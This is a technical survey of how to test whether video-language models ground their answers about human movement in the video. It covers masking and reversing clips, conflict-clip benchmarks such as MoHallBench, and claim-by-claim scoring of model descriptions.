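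Results can depend on how the picture is removed or obscured. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on still images and, in one experiment, added "unknown" as an answer option. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it 5% of the time when three quarters of the image was black and 81% of the time when the image was three parts random noise to one part picture. Most of the other models hardly ever chose it. Running only one of these conditions could therefore mislead a tester about whether Qwen3-VL-32B can detect that visual information is missing.

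Accuracy often stayed well above chance when images were heavily damaged. On questions about whether a certain object is in the picture, the seven models scored 94% to 98% with the full image and 50% to 57% with no image, where chance is 50%. With three quarters of the image black, they still scored 76% to 81%. The visible quarter may have been enough to recognise a scene, such as a kitchen or a baseball field, where some objects are likely. Questions in a second set, A-OKVQA, have four options, so chance is 25%. The models scored 38% to 51% on these without an image, so the text evidently helped, although Lan and colleagues describe the scores as near chance.

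They then blacked out only the object in question. When the mask followed the object's exact outline, the models still answered that the object was there in 67% to 94% of cases. When a black rectangle covered the whole area, this fell to between 44% and 84%. The difference is probably partly because a bat-shaped mask still looks like a bat. An outline-shaped mask would be a poor choice for clips of people, because it would still show the person's movements, such as sitting down, jumping and turning.

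Altering the video can also affect a model without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured the model's preference for yes over no as log p(yes) − log p(no). This preference fell when they removed the object, but often not enough to change the answer. A tester with access to probabilities should report the log-probability difference as well as the answers.

### A single frame

Next, the tester replaces the clip with one of its frames, repeated to the original length. If the model still answers correctly, the question did not require movement. For example, one frame of a man in mid-air over a sandpit is enough to show that he is jumping. A correct answer does not show that the model would ignore movement if a question required it. If the answer becomes wrong, the model needed something from the other frames, though perhaps only an object that appears later. Testing with only the first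 frame makes the video look more necessary than testing with the most informative frame.

*PixFoundation 2.0* (Siam, 2025) applied this test to a related task. The models had to mark the animal, person or object that a phrase identified by its movement, such as "the elephant walking to the left". The score, from 0 to 100, averages how well the marked area overlaps the correct one and how well the outlines match. Sa2VA, a video model for this task, scored 58.9. A simpler system, which identified the target in one automatically chosen frame and used a tracking program to mark it in the others, scored 57.4, so the full video added little to the choice of target.

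Siam then placed each video next to one of its frames, frozen, so that the phrase applied only to the moving half. Sa2VA's score fell to 28.5, and the score of Molmo 2.0, the best system on the normal videos, fell from 70.0 to 40.5. A model that marks the elephant in both halves loses about half its overlap score, because half of the marked area is wrong. Most of the results were near or below that level, so the models seem to have barely distinguished the walking elephant from the still image of it.

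A split screen might confuse a model even without the frozen copy, so Siam replaced the copy with a plain coloured panel and concluded that the layout did not explain the failures. Judging by the single-frame system's errors, a still frame was enough for about half of the 793 phrases. These often named a colour, a shape or a heading, while phrases that described several steps were more likely to need the video.

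Marking an object is easier in one respect than describing a movement. If there is only one dog in the picture, a model can mark "the dog that jumps back" without detecting the jump, but finding the dog isn't enough to describe what it does. Siam's results are therefore good evidence that questions about motion can be answered without detecting the motion, and weaker evidence about what models write in descriptions.

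### Reversed and shuffled frames

Reversing a clip of someone sitting down keeps the furniture, the clothes and every pose, but changes the order of the frames. If a model outputs "sits down" for both versions, its answer did not depend on that order. A correct switch to "stands up" is much better evidence that the model follows the movement than a fall in accuracy when the video is removed, although the model could still make the switch by comparing only the first and last frames.

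The answer key has to change along with the clip. This is easy to get wrong with HumanMoveVQA, because it defines directions relative to the first frame, and the first frame of a reversed clip is the last frame of the original. Reversal turns a move to the left into a move to the right. But if the person has turned 180 degrees by the end of the original clip, left and right also swap, so the move is still to the left. A tester would need to recompute the answers from the reversed track.

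Siam reversed 28 videos and had GPT-4o rewrite the phrases to match, so that "pulling" became "pushing". A manual check removed phrases that fit both directions. Sa2VA scored 61.1 on the reversed videos alone, but this shows little about whether it recognized the direction of movement, because the same object is correct in both directions. When the original and reversed videos were shown side by side, only the half that matched the phrase was correct, and the score fell to 37.0. Its overlap score fell from 55.9 to 31.0, slightly above the half it would have kept by marking both copies. Molmo 2.0 did worse, falling from 59.3 to 24.5. These figures come from only 152 phrases, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

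Shuffling the frames destroys their order without creating another sensible movement. It suits questions about sequence, such as whether someone waved before or after sitting down. If the model still answers correctly, that suggests the order was unnecessary or easy to guess. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a shuffled clip is jerky and unlike ordinary video. Shuffling is usually a better test than reversal unless the opposite movement has a clear name.

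### Another person's clip

The tester can also keep the question and swap in a clip of someone else. This clip is ordinary footage, unlike a blank or shuffled one, so an odd-looking input cannot explain a changed answer. The two clips should have different correct answers, because otherwise a model that gives the same answer for both may be right both times.

If a tester replaces a clip from a gym with one from a kitchen, a model can change its answer because of the room. A clip of another person making a different movement in the same room, with the same furniture, comes closer to isolating the movement. If the model gives the same answer for both of these clips, it probably relied on the setting or the question. If it changes to the correct answer for the new clip, some difference between the clips must have caused the change, but that could be clothing or camera angle until the tester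 has tried several pairs.

The closest result in these studies is for still images. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace an object with an unrelated one, then asked whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but the six models tested answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Many answers probably stayed the same because the rest of the scene was unchanged.

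A tester should also substitute a video that leaves the correct answer unchanged, such as the same movement filmed from another angle. RICH and EgoBody include movements filmed by several cameras at once. HumanMoveVQA defines directions relative to the person's body, so the correct answer to a question is the same from every camera. If a model's answers vary as much between two views of one movement as between two different movements, changes after a substitution are not evidence of grounding.

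When a task compares two performances, swapping the order of the videos serves a similar purpose, but this test belongs under judgements of quality.

### Movement with everything else removed

The final test removes the room, objects, clothes and face, leaving only the body's pose and movement. A correct answer must then come from these or from the wording of the question, so the text-only baseline is still necessary. A wrong answer has several possible explanations, because the video no longer resembles most of the model's training data.

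In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested models on ActPLD, a benchmark that reduces people to moving dots, one on each main joint, against an empty background. The dots come from motion-capture recordings of 158 actions by one person and 70 interactions between two people. The models chose one of three labels for the action or its purpose. They also explained what they saw, and another model judged whether the explanation matched the correct label. For the one-person actions, average scores ranged from 34% to 41%, while two human observers reached 93%.

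Kadambi and colleagues compare these averages with a chance level of 33%, but that applies only to the choice among three labels, not to the free explanations. On the three-way choice alone, the six models averaged between 30% and 41%. With 158 clips, guessing would usually score between 26% and 40.7%, and nine of the twelve scores (two for each model) fall in that range. The models therefore performed at or very near the level of guessing.

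This result does not show that the models cannot recognise human movement. Each model got eight consecutive frames from the middle of the clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. If the video runs at 30 frames per second, eight frames span less than a quarter of a second. A jumping jack takes about a second, so the dots hardly move. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the eight frames as a grid in a single picture, which makes the movement even harder to follow. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that the frames may contain too little information. Unless the two human observers also saw only those eight small frames, they scored 93% with more information than the models had.

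The unfamiliar format is also a problem. Siam considered videos of random moving dots for *PixFoundation 2.0* but rejected them because they differ so much from the training data that the models would need retraining. ActPLD's dots do form a body, but a model trained on few such displays may not recognize it.

Results varied more on the clips of two people, from 29% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have done better with two people than with one because even a still frame shows how far apart two bodies are and which way they face.

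A fairer version of the test would give the models and the human observers the same frames, first eight consecutive ones and then the whole clip at several frame rates. If people also failed with eight frames, the low scores would be little evidence of a weakness specific to the models. The test could also show the same recordings as an ordinary animated body in an empty room. A model that recognised the jumping jack in that form but not as dots would have trouble with the format, not the movement. Skeleton-only exercise videos, which draw lines between the joints, give more visual information than dots but less than a full body.

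## Testing with clips in which the expected action does not happen

To find out what a model does when the video conflicts with its prior, a tester needs a conflict clip, in which the expected action is absent. Removing the video shows only how many questions the model can answer without it.

Preparing clips in which the expected action doesn't happen takes more work than removing the video, because the tester has to be sure that the action is absent and that the model would expect it. Researchers have ensured this in different ways and scored answers by different rules, so scores from different tests aren't interchangeable.

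### Ways to build a conflict clip

When an action is filmed in an unlikely place, the scene can suggest a different action from the one shown. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced UNSCENE, a collection of 719 YouTube videos of this kind, such as people boxing in a library, and 601 videos of places with nobody in them, such as a snow-covered mountain. To get tempting false answers, they gave GPT-4-turbo only the name of a scene or an action and asked what usually goes with it. For a basketball court, its suggestions included dunking and a lay-up, although the person in the video was kicking a ball.

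Models answer two yes-or-no questions about each video, one naming what the video shows and the other naming a tempting alternative. A model gets credit only if it answers yes to the first and no to the second, so random guessing would score 25%. Five earlier models scored 7% to 34% on the empty scenes. They scored 6% to 44% on actions in unusual places, where the model that Bae and colleagues built alongside the test scored 38%.

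These videos test how strongly the scene influences a model's answer more than they test its perception of movement. A single frame is enough to see that nobody is on the mountain, or that two people are boxing in front of bookshelves. This makes an answer of "a person is skiing" more striking, but it also means that a right answer is weak evidence that the model can follow a movement.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, looked for rare events instead, and kept a video only if three annotators agreed that the event was uncommon. In one, a woman on a paddle board falls into the water. The rest of their 400 videos show everyday events, but the questions about them name a different one. GPT-4o correctly answered 91.9% of all the yes-or-no questions, and eight openly available models correctly answered 33% to 65%.

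GPT-4o got every question about the everyday videos right, but the correct answer was always no, so a model that always answered no would have done equally well. The correct answer is also always no for the yes-or-no questions about videos that show a rare event from start to finish. GPT-4o's 92.8% on videos that mix common and rare events is better evidence, because some of those questions are about whether anything unexpected happened, and the correct answer is yes. ShareGPT4Video, an openly available model, probably answered yes to most questions, since it scored 67.9% on the mixed videos and 6.9% on the everyday ones.

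*MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the objects the same and changes the movement. It covers 20 actions, most done with the hands, and has 60 clips for each: 20 of the action, 20 of its opposite and 20 in which neither takes place. For rolling up a sheet of paper, the opposite is unrolling it, and the third kind of clip might show the paper lying on a table with a hand on it. A model again has to answer two questions about one clip correctly.

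Eleven models scored between 0% and 33.5% on these pairs, where coin flips give 25%. VideoLaVIT was right on 99.6% of the questions whose answer was yes and none of those whose answer was no. Its average accuracy of 47.8% is close to what guessing would give, but it got no pairs right because it almost always answered yes. The averages in this study need some care, since the results table lists 48.1% for MiniGPT4-Video, although the mean of its yes and no accuracies is 64.8%.

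In *VIDHALLUC*, Li, Im and Fazli (2024) ask models the same question about two videos. They chose pairs that encoders trained on images and text rate as nearly identical but that an encoder trained on images alone rates as clearly different, so the videos are close in meaning but not in appearance. The correct answer to "Is the prominent action in the video …?" is yes for one video and no for the other. GPT-4o answered correctly for both videos on 81.2% of the questions, people on 95.1%, and the weakest model, Video-ChatGPT, on 9.5%. Since the two videos differ in many ways, a model could get both answers right from the room or the objects, without recognizing the action.

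In *No Place to Hide* (June 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues removed that shortcut by generating both videos. GPT-4.1 wrote a short story with a gap that either of two actions could fill, such as a woman choosing a dress or folding it. Image and video generators then produced the two versions in the same setting, and people discarded pairs in which the background changed. On one measure of visual similarity, the backgrounds within a pair scored 0.94, against 0.21 for random pairs.

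Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models on the yes-or-no questions, with 49.2%, while people scored 74.3%. The score combines two requirements, answering the same question correctly for both videos and answering every question about one video correctly. People may have lost points because of this strict scoring or because the generated footage was ambiguous. The questions also cover objects and scenes, so 49.2% does not measure performance on human movement alone.

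Huang and colleagues measure yes-bias as the share of questions to which a model answers yes, minus the share whose correct answer is yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −2.1 percentage points, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its errors. LLaMA-VID, an older model, scored +49.8 points; the maximum on a balanced set of questions is +50.

Pairing two questions about one clip, or two clips under one question, detects a model that always gives the same answer. Pairing clips tests grounding more directly, because the model has to change its answer when the clip changes. The scores from the 2024 and 2025 tests are mostly out of date, since nearly all the models tested are from 2023 or 2024. The test designs are still useful, and Chen and colleagues combined several of them in MoHallBench.

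### Choosing actions that a model should expect

MoHallBench, from July 2026, has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions. For the yes-or-no questions, the action is absent from half the clips. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark to test ten openly available models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the largest current systems behave.

The first part of the test uses objects. To find out which action an object suggests, Chen and colleagues counted the labels in Charades, the collection of home videos. With N for a number of labels, the conditional probability of an action given an object is

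P(action | object) = N(object, action) / N(object)

A high value does not prove a special link, because some actions, such as holding, are common with almost every object. Chen and colleagues therefore also computed the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the action's share for this object with its share for all objects together:

PMI(object, action) = log [P(action | object) / P(action)]

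For a chair and sitting, the conditional probability is 0.97 and the PMI is 2.52. Undoing the natural logarithm gives a ratio of 12.4, so sitting is about twelve times as common with chairs as across all objects. For a cup, glass or bottle and drinking, the conditional probability is only 0.25, but the PMI is 4.43 and the ratio is 84. The conditional probability is low because people do many other things with these containers, and the PMI is high because they rarely drink from anything else.

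The test includes a false action if its conditional probability is high, its PMI is positive and it does not appear in the clip. The true actions come from the less common half of what people do with the object. A model that names the usual action therefore does badly on both kinds of question.

The second part does the same with 15 kinds of room. The third uses actions that usually follow one another. In Charades, for example, the next labelled action after opening a book was closing it in 14 of 15 cases. Chen and colleagues cut the expected neighbouring action out of clips and asked models whether it was there. Some of these probabilities are based on very few examples.

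All these figures describe a collection of home videos, which only approximates what a model expects. A tester could instead measure each model's own prior without showing it the clips, then sort the conflict clips by that prior.

To test missing endings, Chen and colleagues chose eleven sports with a predictable last step: landing in the jumps and gymnastics events, entering the water in diving, and release in the throws. They used existing annotations of where each step begins to remove every frame from the start of the last step onwards, then asked about that step for both the full and the cut clips. The visual change at the cut is clearer in some sports than in others. A frame just before a javelin leaves the hand looks much like one just after, so some errors on the throws may come from misperceiving the frames rather than from expecting the release.

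The remaining two parts test confusion between similar actions. In one, the false action is closely related to the true one, such as the Heimlich manoeuvre for a clip of cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The other uses the pairs of near-identical clips from one source video.

### Scoring the answers by hand

Chen and colleagues ask two opposite questions about each action. For a dive, they ask "Does the video show entering the water?" and "Does the video show no one entering the water?" If the clip stops before the diver enters the water, the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

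Accuracy on absent actions is the average of the two:

Accuracy = ½ × (share right on the plain question + share right on the opposed question)

Consistency is the share of clips for which the two answers agree in meaning, as shown by their opposite wording, whether or not they are true. A few hypothetical models illustrate how the measures work together.

| Behaviour | Accuracy, action present | Accuracy, action absent | Consistency | Pair accuracy |
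|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always answers as if the action happened | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the cut sports clips, InternVL3 was right on 0.8% of the plain questions and 10.4% of the opposed ones, an average of 5.6%. Its consistency was 94.5% over whole and cut clips together and 89.4% on the cut clips alone. These results are close to the third row. Its answers to both the plain and the opposed questions implied that the ending was there.

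MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored much higher on the same absent endings, at 48.7%, but it answered yes to nearly every question, as in the first row. It wrongly answered yes to 99.4% of the plain questions, which asked whether the ending was there, and was right on 96.8% of the opposed ones. Its consistency was 9.1%. InternVL3 wrongly answered yes to 99.2% of the plain questions. An accuracy near 50% on absent actions is therefore meaningless without the consistency score.

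The table gives the results on the cut clips for all ten models, in percent. Consistency and pair accuracy also use results from the whole clips. The last column gives the share of free descriptions of cut clips that include the missing ending.

| Model | Plain question right | Opposed question right | Average | Consistency | Pair accuracy | Invented endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.8 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 66.2 |
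| LLaVA-Video-7B | 14.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 6.9 | 36.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.6 | 96.8 | 48.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| Molmo-2-8B | 25.7 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 85.2 | 11.1 | 43.3 |
| Perception-LM-8B | 20.4 | 54.4 | 37.4 | 63.5 | 22.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0 | 84.5 | 42.3 | 21.9 | 7.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 82.4 | 11.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.0 | 24.9 | 14.5 | 85.0 | 11.5 | 57.0 |
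| Tarsier2-7B | 47.7 | 12.4 | 30.1 | 78.9 | 29.1 | 5.7 |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 13.3 | 25.5 | 19.4 | 82.3 | 18.1 | 52.4 |

High consistency can also come from a fixed answer to one of the two questions. Qwen2.5-VL, with 14.0% accuracy and 82.4% consistency, seems to answer no to any question containing "no one", whatever the clip shows. In all six parts of the test, it answered yes to the opposed question at most 0.4% of the time when yes was right. Whenever it answers no to the opposed question and yes to the plain one, the two answers count as consistent. InternVL3 shows the same pattern of low accuracy and high consistency more strongly, but its answers to the opposed question vary. It correctly answered yes to that question for 40% of the absent actions in the object part and 56% in the scene part.

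Averaging the results from the two questions hides the fact that a model like Qwen2.5-VL does better on the plain question than on the opposed one. In the object part, it answered the plain question correctly for 50.0% of the actions that were present and 76.1% of those that were absent, a balanced accuracy of 63%. Its balanced accuracy on the opposed question was exactly 50%. A tester should therefore report the results for each wording separately before combining them.

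Pair accuracy in MoHallBench appears to be the share of pairs for which a model answers the same wording correctly for both the whole clip and the cut clip, averaged over the two wordings. Tarsier2's results fit this rule. It was right on 98.4% of the questions about whole clips under either wording. Combined with its accuracy on cut clips, this puts the share of pairs it got right between 46.1% and 47.7% for the plain question and between 10.8% and 12.4% for the opposed one. The average of these is 28.5% to 30.1%, which includes its reported pair accuracy of 29.1%. The formula could also mean that both wordings must be right for the same clip, but Tarsier2's results rule this out, because it was right on only 12.4% of the opposed questions about cut clips.

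Random guessing still scores 25% under this rule, and nine of the ten models score lower than that on the missing endings. Under a stricter rule, a model must get all four answers right, covering both wordings for both clips, and random guessing would score 6.25%. Tarsier2 scores 9.3% and Perception-LM 7.4%, while the other eight models score below chance.

Pair accuracy varied with the source of the false action:

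| What suggests the false action | Lowest of ten models | Highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in the clip | 17.3% | 36.8% | Perception-LM |
| The room | 26.3% | 63.1% | Perception-LM |
| The action before or after | 14.3% | 34.8% | Perception-LM |
| The start of a sports sequence | 5.5% | 29.1% | Tarsier2 |
| A closely related action | 16.4% | 39.3% | Qwen3-VL |
| A near-identical clip | 17.4% | 36.2% | Qwen3-VL |

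Rooms did the least harm, which makes sense given how weakly they predict what people do.

### Errors grow with the strength of the expectation

Chen and colleagues tested whether errors depend on the strength of the expectation by giving Qwen3-VL false actions sorted into four bands of conditional probability. For objects, accuracy on absent actions was 57.3% in the lowest band, then 55.2%, 25.0% and 22.9% in the higher ones. Almost all of the drop came between the second and third bands, where the action begins to make up more than half of everything people do with the object. The percentages are consistent with only 48 clips per band, so the small differences between the first two bands and between the last two may be due to chance. Accuracy also fell overall for rooms, from 66.2% to 48.6%, and for neighbouring actions, from 40.8% to 18.4%, though not at every step in either case.

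The clearest result comes from clips of dives cut at different points. The next table shows how often Qwen3-VL correctly answered that the diver did not enter the water.

| Share of the dive in the clip | Plain question right | Opposed question right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 45.0% | 63.3% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 41.4% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
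| 50% | 0.1% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

No clip in the table shows a diver reaching the water, so the right answer is always the same, but the clips vary in how much of the dive they show. At 30%, the diver is still taking off, and the model already answers the plain question wrongly six times out of seven. A simple bias toward answering yes would also have caused errors at 10%, and it would have raised the score on the opposed question rather than sharply lowering it.

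The decline may occur because the model predicts the next step from the steps it has seen, as Chen and colleagues conclude. Alternatively, the model may recognise the clip as a dive, with more certainty the longer it runs, and then answer yes to anything that belongs to a dive. Cutting the beginning of the clip would help to distinguish these explanations. If a clip starts with the diver in mid-air and the model answers just as readily that it shows the takeoff, the model is relying on having recognised the dive rather than predicting the next step.

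Similarity between the false action and the true one can also cause errors, even without a strong prior. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 40.9% when the two actions were closely related, 83.7% when they were more distantly related, and 87.6% when they were more distant still, so the model can reject an absent action when nothing in the clip resembles it. Accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 12.5% as the clip looked more like one that did contain the action. A tester who wants to attribute errors to expectation should therefore choose false actions that are likely in the setting but look different from what the person does.

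Among actions with a high conditional probability, accuracy was highest for those most specific to the object or room, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Chen and colleagues had expected these actions to cause the most errors. For rooms, accuracy was 66.6% for the actions with the highest PMI, 60.6% for the middle group and 41.7% for the lowest. For objects, the figures were 67.3%, 21.9% and 30.3%. Qwen3-VL often rejected actions particular to the setting but accepted generic ones, such as picking something up, putting it down or entering.

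Their explanation is that a generic action fits almost any scene, so a model accepts it without visual confirmation, whereas a specific action requires particular evidence. That is plausible, but missing labels may also contribute. Picking something up takes only a moment, and the Charades annotators may have left it out of the labels for some clips where it happened. The model's "yes" would then be correct but counted as an error.

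PMI also complicates the result because it can never exceed −log P(action). Sitting makes up about 7.8% of all labelled actions with objects, so its PMI can be at most 2.55, and its PMI with a chair is almost that high. Grasping is rare in the data and reaches 6.16 with a doorknob, although people grasp doorknobs less consistently than they sit in chairs. An action can therefore have a low PMI because it is common overall, even if it is nearly the only thing people do with the object. The safest interpretation is that the model is more likely to report an absent action if that action is common than if it is rare.

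Giving Qwen3-VL more frames helped it recognize actions that were present, up to a point, but also made it more likely to accept absent ones. In the object part, with 2 frames per clip, it answered the plain question correctly for 29.0% of the present actions and 73.5% of the absent ones. These figures were 65.6% and 54.0% with 32 frames, and 66.7% and 50.6% with 128. Models compared on conflict clips should therefore get the same number of frames. Otherwise, a difference in how often they answer yes may look like a difference in grounding.

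### What the wording of the question adds

Tarsier2 had the best pair accuracy on the missing endings, at 29.1%, barely above chance. It wrongly accepted the ending in 52.3% of plain questions, but when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe the sequence of actions in the cut clips, only 5.7% of its descriptions contained the ending.

All ten models accepted the missing ending more often when asked about it than they wrote it into descriptions. Qwen3-VL accepted it in 96.0% of plain questions and wrote it into 57.0% of its descriptions. For LLaVA-Video, the rates were 85.7% and 36.0%. Naming the ending in a question seems to make the error more likely. This is consistent with Sethuraman and colleagues' finding that a leading prompt can remove nearly all of a video's influence on the answer. A yes-or-no test therefore overstates how often a model would invent the movement in a description.

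But the two numbers measure different things. A yes-or-no question forces the model to say whether the ending happened, while a description can leave it out. Chen and colleagues counted a description as wrong only if it clearly implied the ending, so doubtful cases and vague sentences such as "an athlete performs a dive" passed. They also collected descriptions only for the cut clips. If Tarsier2 seldom mentions the water entry in complete dives either, its 5.7% reflects brief or cautious descriptions rather than better perception. Running the same prompt on the whole clips would settle this. A model that mentions the entry in most complete dives but almost no cut ones is describing what the clip shows.

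GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern in the older test of rare events. It answered 91.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 48.0% of its descriptions were correct. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues required a description to match the rare event, so they counted a description of the paddle board that left out the fall as wrong. Chen and colleagues do not penalize omissions. GPT-4o also received only eight frames from each video, and a brief accident may have happened between them. Neither result shows that models are generally better at describing than at answering, or the reverse.

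Models can also score higher when they are offered several answers. In the object part of MoHallBench, Tarsier2 picked the true action from four options 73.7% of the time, but its pair accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 24.5%. Chance is 25% in both formats. Li and colleagues found a similar gap: most of their models scored at least 20 points higher on multiple choice than on yes-or-no questions about the same videos. They argue that a model can compare the options in a multiple-choice question but has nothing to compare the false action with in a yes-or-no question.

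Part of that gap arises because a model must answer both yes-or-no questions in a pair correctly. If it answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 64% of the time. A bias towards answering yes also lowers pair accuracy but doesn't affect a choice among four actions. Multiple choice is therefore an easier test of whether a model can recognise a movement, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model would accept a movement that never happened.

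The answer options can also affect the result. In the part with near-identical clips, the options for a clip without the action were the action from the matching clip, two random actions and "None of these". Qwen3-VL chose the matching clip's action 78.6% of the time. The model could have reached that answer by elimination, because it was the only named action that fitted the scene. Including a second absent action that also fits the scene would make the choice fairer.

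To separate the model's expectation from the effect of the question, a tester can ask several questions about the same clip, each in a separate conversation so that the wording of one can't influence the answer to another. The first can be neutral, such as "What is the last thing the diver does in this clip?" The plain yes-or-no question then shows how the answer changes when the question names the ending. The opposed question could be "Does the clip end while the diver is still in the air?" instead of the awkward "no one entering the water", because a model that tends to answer no to negative wording can still get it right. The tester should also ask each question about the complete dive. If the errors appear only when the question names the ending, much of the expectation comes from the question. If the model also describes a water entry that no frame contains when asked the neutral question,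 the expectation comes from the model.

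## Checking free descriptions claim by claim

A free description doesn't have to mention any particular detail, so it can avoid errors by being vague. "A man is in a room with a chair" is true whether he sits down, leans on the chair or trips over it. A test of free descriptions therefore has to count omissions as well as errors.

*OmniCapBench* (October 2026) tests how models describe the picture and sound of a video. Of nine models, the small, openly available MiniCPM-o-2.6 had the highest precision on scenes, 76.3%, meaning that the annotations supported most of what it wrote. But its recall was only 20.4%, because it left out most of what the annotations contained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as precise, at 75.6%, and had a recall of 51.8%.

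### What word-overlap scores reward

The traditional automatic scores compare a description with a reference caption by its wording. BLEU measures how many of the description's words, and of its sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference. CIDEr also compares sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection of captions. Here is an invented reference with two descriptions, each 15 words long:

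- Reference: "A man walks to the chair, puts his left hand on it and walks away."
- Wrong: "A man walks to the chair, puts his left hand on it and sits down."
- Right: "Someone approaches a seat, rests one palm on it for a moment, then heads off."

The wrong description shares 13 of its 15 words with the reference, the right one only 3. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the matches for sequences of one to four words. For the wrong description it is

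(13/15 × 12/14 × 11/13 × 10/12)^(1/4) = 0.85

The right description scores 0 because no three-word sequence matches. A further weakness of CIDEr is that it gives little weight to phrases that are common in captions of home videos, such as "sits down", so inventing the most expected action may lower the score very little.

The same gap between wording and content appears in real results. In *Open-UniMo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe recorded body movement in text. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its CIDEr score on 1,000 movements rose from 11.5 to 27.7 and its BLEU-4 score from 12.0 to 21.3. Another model's average rating of the descriptions' content rose only from 2.91 to 2.94 out of 5. Most of the gain was therefore in wording, unless the rating model failed to detect real improvements in content.

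### From a description to a list of claims

The alternative is to split the description into single claims and check each one. *MotionAtlas* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a claim about movement into a subject, an action, a time, and one attribute with its value. "He raises his left arm twice, then turns" contains at least five claims: he raises an arm, it is the left one, he does so twice, he turns, and the turn comes last.

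Annotators should list the facts of the clip before they read any model's description, so that the description cannot influence the list. They then mark each claim in the description as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and check their list for facts the description omitted.

Kinematic measurements can settle some claims. Pose-estimation software locates the joints in each frame. If u points from the knee to the hip and w from the knee to the ankle, the knee angle is

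angle = arccos(u · w / (|u| |w|))

A straight leg gives a knee angle of nearly 180°, and each squat appears as a dip when that angle is plotted over time, so squats can be counted by counting the dips. *KPM-Bench* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates ten joint angles this way and uses an angle only if the software's confidence in all three points that define it is above 0.6. A claim about an angle that fails this check is unverifiable rather than false.

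Claims about left and right need a fixed convention. HumanMoveVQA uses the person's own left, whereas Lin and colleagues' instructions for writing captions use the viewer's. If someone faces the camera and steps to their own left, they move right in the picture, so the claim "steps left" is true under the first convention and false under the second.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical clip, a woman stands beside a bench. The annotators list ten facts about her movement. She raises an arm above her head, it is her right arm, and she lowers it again. She squats, she does so three times, her knees bend to about a right angle, and the squats come after the arm raise. She then turns to her right, puts a hand on the bench and walks past it.

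A model writes, "The woman raises her left arm above her head. Then she squats four times, bending her knees to a right angle and keeping her heels on the floor. Finally, she sits down on the bench."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She raises an arm above her head | A wrist rises above the head | Supported |
| It is her left arm | The right wrist rises | Contradicted |
| She squats | Both knee angles dip | Supported |
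| She squats four times | There are three dips | Contradicted |
| Her knees bend to a right angle | The lowest angles are 90° to 95° | Supported |
| Her heels stay on the floor | The bench hides her feet | Unverifiable |
| The squats follow the arm raise | The wrist rises before the first dip | Supported |
| She sits down on the bench | She walks past it | Contradicted |

Four claims are supported, three contradicted and one unverifiable. Of the ten annotated facts, the description gets four right and two wrong, and leaves out four.

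Precision = supported / (supported + contradicted) = 4/7 = 57%

Recall = facts described correctly / all annotated facts = 4/10 = 40%

Share contradicted = contradicted / all claims = 3/8 = 37.5%

Counting the unverifiable claim as wrong would lower precision to 50%, so a tester should report such claims separately. The description "The woman squats" would score 100% for precision and 10% for recall.

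The result also depends on how the description is split into claims. If "raises her left arm" and "squats four times" each count as one claim, the description contains six claims, three of them contradicted, and the share contradicted rises from 37.5% to 50%. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both split descriptions by the same rule.

The three errors probably have different causes. The wrong arm could be a mirror-image confusion, and the extra squat a miscount. The claim about sitting down is the most likely to come from the model's prior, because people often sit on benches. A supported claim, such as the knees reaching a right angle, can also come from the prior, since people often squat to that depth. To find such claims, the tester can ask the model, without any video, to describe a woman doing squats beside a bench. Supported claims that also appear in that text are weak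 evidence that the model's description is grounded in the video.

### Scoring claims by grammar

Splitting descriptions by hand is slow. Lin and colleagues automated it in February 2026 with Motion Parsing and Extraction (MoPE), which uses grammatical analysis instead of a language model as judge. The program first works out whom each pronoun refers to. One parser then converts the sentences into a graph of who does what to whom, and another marks the grammatical relations between words. From the graph and these relations, MoPE extracts each action with its subject, object and direction, and orders the actions using words such as "then" and "after".

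MoPE looks for three classes of error: actions that did not happen, actions in the wrong order and movements in the wrong direction. It extracts the actions from a reference caption as well and combines three comparisons into a score called Mo-Hall:

Mo-Hall = a × F1 for actions + b × share of action pairs in the right order + c × share of directions that are right

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Higher scores are better, despite the name. Lin and colleagues wrote reference captions by hand for 215 clips covering 20 types of movement. They also gave GPT-4.1 each video and its reference caption and had it count the same three classes of error. The table adds BERTScore, which compares words by learned vectors and so accepts synonyms. It comes from a different set of clips.

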